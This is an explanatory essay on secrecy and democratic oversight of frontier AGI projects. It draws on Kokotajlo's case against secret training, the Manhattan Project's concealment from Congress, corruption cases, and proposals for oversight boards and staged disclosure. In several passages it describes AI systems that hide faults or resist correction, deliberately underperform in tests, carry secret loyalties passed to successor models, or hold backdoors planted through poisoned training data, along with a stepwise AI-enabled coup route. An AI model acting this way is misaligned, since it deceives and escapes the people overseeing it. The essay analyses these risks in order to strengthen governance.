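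In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. The government might not need to own AI companies to run such a project. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defence and control the supply of materials they need. Used very broadly, the Act might stop anyone else from training a frontier model, although this would face legal challenges.

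### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secret development in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030. He expects the leaders of the company that does to hide it for some months while they use it to automate their research and build stronger systems. They would hide it for fear of a public backlash, faster rivals and anyone who might shut them down. Automation would help them keep the secret, since fewer human researchers would need to know.

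Kokotajlo argues that even a leader who wanted power for himself would tell the president about the project. If an employee exposed a project the president knew nothing about, the White House might close it. But if the president already knew, and believed that secrecy kept the technology from China, he would see the employee as a traitor. The White House could also help tighten security and discredit the leaker. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

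But a developer who tells the president risks having him take over the project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) expects governments to be strongly tempted to interfere with a successful AGI company and to find national security reasons for doing so. A company leader who feared this might hide AGI from the president too. The president's involvement is therefore plausible for one kind of project, but less certain than Kokotajlo suggests.

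If he is right, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide what to do about their findings. The White House would invite few outside experts, because any of them could leak information. The group would have to settle questions such as whether the AI should obey the company or the government in a dispute, and whether to accept a slower, weaker design whose reasoning people could read.

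Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably build AI that is smarter than people and has the wrong goals, while believing that nothing was wrong. Some faults lead an AI system to hide them or resist correction, and once the system is more capable than its overseers, one such fault could be catastrophic. He expects hurried, automated development to produce at least a few of these.

His rough probabilities add up to only about 95%. He gives about 35% to what seems to be the fully aligned outcome, in which the system has the goals its makers would endorse on reflection, and a total of 60% to the bad outcomes. One of those bad outcomes is a sixth type of failure that his list never describes. His argument for more scrutiny doesn't depend on these numbers, since even a much smaller risk would justify having more people look for it.

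Even if the AI system were safe, the same few people would hold unprecedented power. They might intend to give it up but fear being tried for reckless decisions they had made during the project, and they could then ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers, and that the best protection was for responsible people to finish first. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that China's government will learn of the project through spying. He also now thinks that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse this much power. He no longer treats openness as all or nothing, since the public could know what a model can do while its weights stay secured.

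### How the premises fared in 2026

Developers keep their best models to themselves at first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes internal use lasting weeks or months. But news of Anthropic's Mythos Preview leaked before the company announced it, and a model's existence seems harder to hide than its test results.

A developer may also prefer to publicize a model it is withholding. In August 2025 the public knew that OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition, although OpenAI planned to hold it back for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Kokotajlo expects companies to stop publicizing unreleased models as they get closer to AGI, and no evidence from 2026 can settle whether they will.

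There is no public evidence that the White House has helped a developer hide a model from Congress. The executive branch sometimes learns things first, as government testers did with Mythos Preview, but the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president appoints, has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. This looks more like ordinary contact between government and industry than collusion.

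Kokotajlo's worry about the small number of judges has held up better. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testing before release still depends on voluntary access. One expert told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he blamed this for short testing periods and limited access. OpenAI's pilot programme admits four outside groups, far short of the 10,000 outside researchers that Kokotajlo wants.

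The pauses of 2026 are slight evidence against his claim that everyone is already racing at full speed. They suggest that companies can still speed up, so news of a rival's breakthrough might make the race worse, as some race models predict. But rivals were already close behind the leaders, and secrecy would have to slow them a great deal to justify losing outside scrutiny.

### How the Manhattan Project handled Congress

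Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from most of Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. A declassified memo by Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, shows how they did it (Patterson, 1945). He wrote it on February 25, 1945, less than five months before the first bomb test.

The War Department took the money from two broad budget lines, one for the Army's engineers and another called "Expediting Production". When it needed more, officials told a House subcommittee in a closed meeting, in general terms, that a secret project required large sums. The secretary of war had spoken to the Speaker and other leaders about it. By February the project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. Patterson told one subcommittee the cost but declined to answer several other questions, and its members did not object.

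A Senate committee set up by Harry Truman to look for waste in war spending once decided to inspect the plant at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, had wanted to visit a year earlier, until Patterson talked him out of it. Engel now threatened to demand an investigation unless he was told more.

Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough list of the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested letting two senators and two representatives tour the main sites, if congressional leaders picked exceptionally discreet people. Engel could use the list to judge whether the housing was extravagant, but not whether the country should build an atomic bomb or what might go wrong if it did.

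Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that even they received minimal information. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but did not receive a full account until after President Roosevelt died in April.

Information about the Manhattan Project did leak. Its official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, or about one for every 80 people on the payroll in February 1945 (Aftergood, 2014). These scattered leaks did not give Congress enough to judge the project, but foreign spies learned more. In 1944 the project's own historians wrongly believed that every serious attempt at espionage had been stopped, as Aftergood explains in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). When Truman mentioned a new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, the Soviets already knew about the programme, according to the National Constitution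 Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. One of their sources was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with full access, whom the project did not stop by keeping Engel away from the plants.

The United States revealed the atomic bomb's existence by using it in August 1945, but secrecy about its effects lasted longer. Kaplan (2023), in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*, reports on declassified papers showing that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, was at first ignorant of the effects of radiation, then denied them, and finally deceived Congress and the public deliberately. An official who controls the only expert information can easily mislead Congress and the public, even when everyone knows that the weapon exists.

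The Manhattan Project's leaders had good reasons to tell very few people about the bomb. The country was at war, the leaders of Congress had agreed, and an open debate would have alerted Germany and Japan. But these reasons don't explain why none of the people who were told got the expert help they would have needed to question the War Department's account.

### Two corruption cases

Both cases involve military contractors who bribed officials, and both ended in US federal courts. Secrecy protected one much more directly than the other.

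Randy Cunningham, a Republican representative from California, sat on the House intelligence committee and the subcommittee that funds defence. In November 2005 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and tax evasion, and admitted taking at least $2.4 million in bribes from defence contractors. One of them, Mitchell Wade, bought Cunningham's house for $1.675 million and resold it at a $700,000 loss. Prosecutors produced a price list that Cunningham had written on congressional notepaper. Its first entry listed a boat worth $140,000 as the price of $16 million in contracts.

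Some of the money Cunningham steered to these contractors came from classified budgets. Most members of Congress could not see what the classified contracts were for, so they could not ask whether the military needed them. A later inquiry for the intelligence committee found that he had exploited his seat on the committee and that staff had gone along with his requests despite warning signs.

Cunningham was exposed by a reporter, Marcus Stern, rather than by anyone inside the classified system. In June 2005 Stern noticed the price of the house in public property records. Cunningham resigned after pleading guilty, and a judge sentenced him to eight years and four months in prison. Bribes paid in a less visible way might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

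Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman known as "Fat Leonard", supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports with tugboats, fuel and waste removal. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to bribery and fraud, having overcharged the Navy by tens of millions of dollars. He had given officers cash, luxury travel and prostitutes, and in return they passed him classified ship schedules and helped send ships to ports where his company could charge the most.

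Francis's contracts were not secret, so rivals and Navy staff could complain about his bills, and some did. John Beliveau, a corrupt agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, kept him in business by sending him confidential reports on the inquiries into his company, which let him stay ahead of them. The agency eventually planted a false report that the case was closed. Francis then felt safe enough to travel to San Diego, where agents arrested him in September 2013.

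Prosecutors charged more than 30 people. Francis fled house arrest in 2022, returned from Venezuela in a prisoner exchange and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. By then, courts had thrown out several officers' felony convictions because of misconduct by prosecutors.

Few people could question a secret AI project's contracts, as in Cunningham's case, and a bribed investigator could warn the people running it about the few who tried. Neither case shows how common corruption is in classified work, because undetected corruption leaves no court record.

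### Exclusive access and hidden loyalties

People at the top of a secret AI project could go beyond seeking contracts and try to seize control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to do this. Today, anyone planning a coup has to persuade soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and many would refuse or reveal the plan. AI workers and military robots could replace those people. Two of the dangers described in the paper depend heavily on secrecy.

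Exclusive access means a few people control much stronger AI than anyone else has. A chief executive might demand unrestricted use of the best internal model, perhaps because monitoring slowed him down, while staff and customers got weaker versions. A president might demand the same for national security reasons. If AI then replaced the human researchers, almost nobody else would know what the newest model could do.

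Such a group could ask the AI to design autonomous weapons and run the factory that makes them, with no workers who might raise the alarm. It could also use the AI to hack robots the army already owned. The attackers would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Even without robots, the AI could plan propaganda and search the constitution for loopholes.

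A hidden loyalty is an instruction, built into an AI system, to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. It could spread in steps:

1. An executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next model secretly loyal to him.
3. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The army buys a system descended from them, tests it and finds nothing wrong.
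5. The executive gives the order.

The army's inspectors might miss a model's secret loyalty because the developer's AI is better at hiding it than their own AI is at finding it, or because they lack access to the training data. The model could also do badly in tests on purpose so that outsiders underestimate it.

The three researchers stress that all this requires AI well beyond what existed in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think that only the simpler version is possible so far: a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, such as a code phrase. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. A model that schemed on someone's behalf in any situation, without a trigger, would need more awareness and independence than they believe current models have. The agents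 that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed a good deal of independence, but nobody has suggested that they were secretly working for a person.

Telling the public what a model can do would make hidden capabilities less likely, but it wouldn't end exclusive access. Everyone might know that the president had the only copy of a powerful system and still be unable to resist it. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share the capabilities themselves with several independent groups, and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. Developers should also guard against their own senior executives, who could switch off the safeguards.

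### The security case for secrecy

Some things about a frontier model should stay secret, including its weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. A model that nobody else has yet is the most valuable one to steal. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that developers' security is probably too weak to stop a capable foreign government.

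AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how the company designs its models, and that a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers, the highest of which should withstand the world's best attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second level. Reaching the fifth would be extremely expensive for one company and might slow its research, so there is a good argument for governments to help.

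Internal models are also exposed to sabotage. Developers change them often during testing, and each change gives an intruder a chance to tamper with them. If a model helps to train its successors, the damage could spread to them. Developers should keep their training-data filters secret, because an attacker who knows how they work can write poisoned text that gets through. This protection is only partial, since anyone can still post such text on the public internet. In 2025 a lone security researcher used public code repositories to plant a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Banerjee and Aarne.

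A model's findings can be dangerous even if the model itself isn't released. For example, criminals could exploit a software flaw that a model had found if the developer published it before anyone fixed it. AI Frontiers suggests using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders get the model first, roughly as they did with Mythos Preview.

These are strong reasons to guard weights, training methods and unrepaired flaws, but weaker reasons to hide a model's existence from legislators or its safety results from outside scientists. Kokotajlo admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner if capabilities were published, but he thinks this would do little harm because China would know already. That assumption could fail if a government helped a developer build security good enough to keep foreign spies out, since a public announcement might then reveal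 something new to them. In that case, limited, confidential oversight would be more attractive than full publication.

### Letting more people check

Governments can widen the circle of people who know without telling everyone. The table compares five ways to do it.

| Design | Who would learn the secret | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared committee | A few legislators and their staff | Question officials and withhold money | Members can't consult outside experts or warn the public |
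| Inspector general | Investigators inside the government | Examine records and report to Congress | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| Staged disclosure | Officials, then legislators, then the public | Object before the next step | The project may delay the next stage |
| Expert board | Specialists with legal powers | Refuse permission to train or use a model | The board may come to share the project's aims |
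| Open global investment | Regulators and, in part, shareholders | Regulate the company or vote on its leaders | Votes depend on wealth |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee of both houses of Congress and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. Today's intelligence committees date from the 1970s, but for the most sensitive covert actions abroad, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. A domestic AGI project would not clearly fall under that rule, so Congress would have to decide who must hear about it.

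Access to a secret programme can be nearly useless to legislators who have no expert help. After a secret briefing on the National Security Agency's surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff. A committee overseeing secret AI would need cleared specialists who could test the model. It would also need a check on its own members, since Cunningham sat on a committee that oversaw secret programmes.

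An inspector general can follow one programme full time and read its records. US law also lets intelligence employees take urgent complaints to an inspector general, who can pass credible ones on towards Congress. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, so they offer the least protection when the president is part of the secret. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

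Staged disclosure works best if a law fixes the stages in advance. For example, a cleared committee could learn of a training run when it begins, all members of the legislature could get a summary before wide internal use, and the public could see the test results a few months later. Without a schedule, officials will tend to release whatever calms the person asking, as Patterson did with Engel.

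Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's AI reaches a certain capability score, the company should publish its best internal results and its reasons for believing the model is safe. It should also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under close monitoring. If 50 people would otherwise have checked the model, that is 200 times as many. The researchers could look for hidden goals without getting a copy of the weights. But the company would find it hard to stop so many people from talking about what they saw.

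Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a government project safer if one happens. Under the proposal, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, grew by a set factor. OpenAI's framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. Over a 64-fold increase, those factors would lead to six, three and two reports respectively.

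Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but extending the pause would require more senior approval. A board of civilian experts would have the final say on restarting. The board would also have to approve each major step, such as starting training or internal use, by a supermajority. An employee who disagreed with a decision could appeal anonymously to a panel through a representative. Congress would give the board its powers by law.

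This would probably catch many honest mistakes. But Hastings-Woodhouse's list of who would receive reports of dangerous abilities includes the board, chosen executive branch officials and teams inside the project, but not Congress. If the president and the board agreed to hide something, legislators might hear of it no sooner than Engel did. Adding a cleared congressional committee to the list would be a simple improvement.

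Bostrom would rather keep AGI in private companies that investors all over the world can buy into. The government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. The companies and the government would then each have a kind of veto over the other, and the work would be more transparent than in a project run by the security services. A US government project would also exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the US.

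How open such a company would be depends partly on where it lists its shares. Bostrom names disclosure duties as one reason AI companies have avoided the stock market, and mentions that listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda could reduce these duties, though this would give up much of the transparency. Selling shares to many investors also doesn't necessarily give them control, as Anthropic's founder-controlled voting share shows.

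The plan also relies on powerful people owning shares, so that they have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. Ethics rules usually try to prevent such conflicts of interest. A legislator with a large holding in an AGI company would also have a financial reason to vote against an expensive safety rule.
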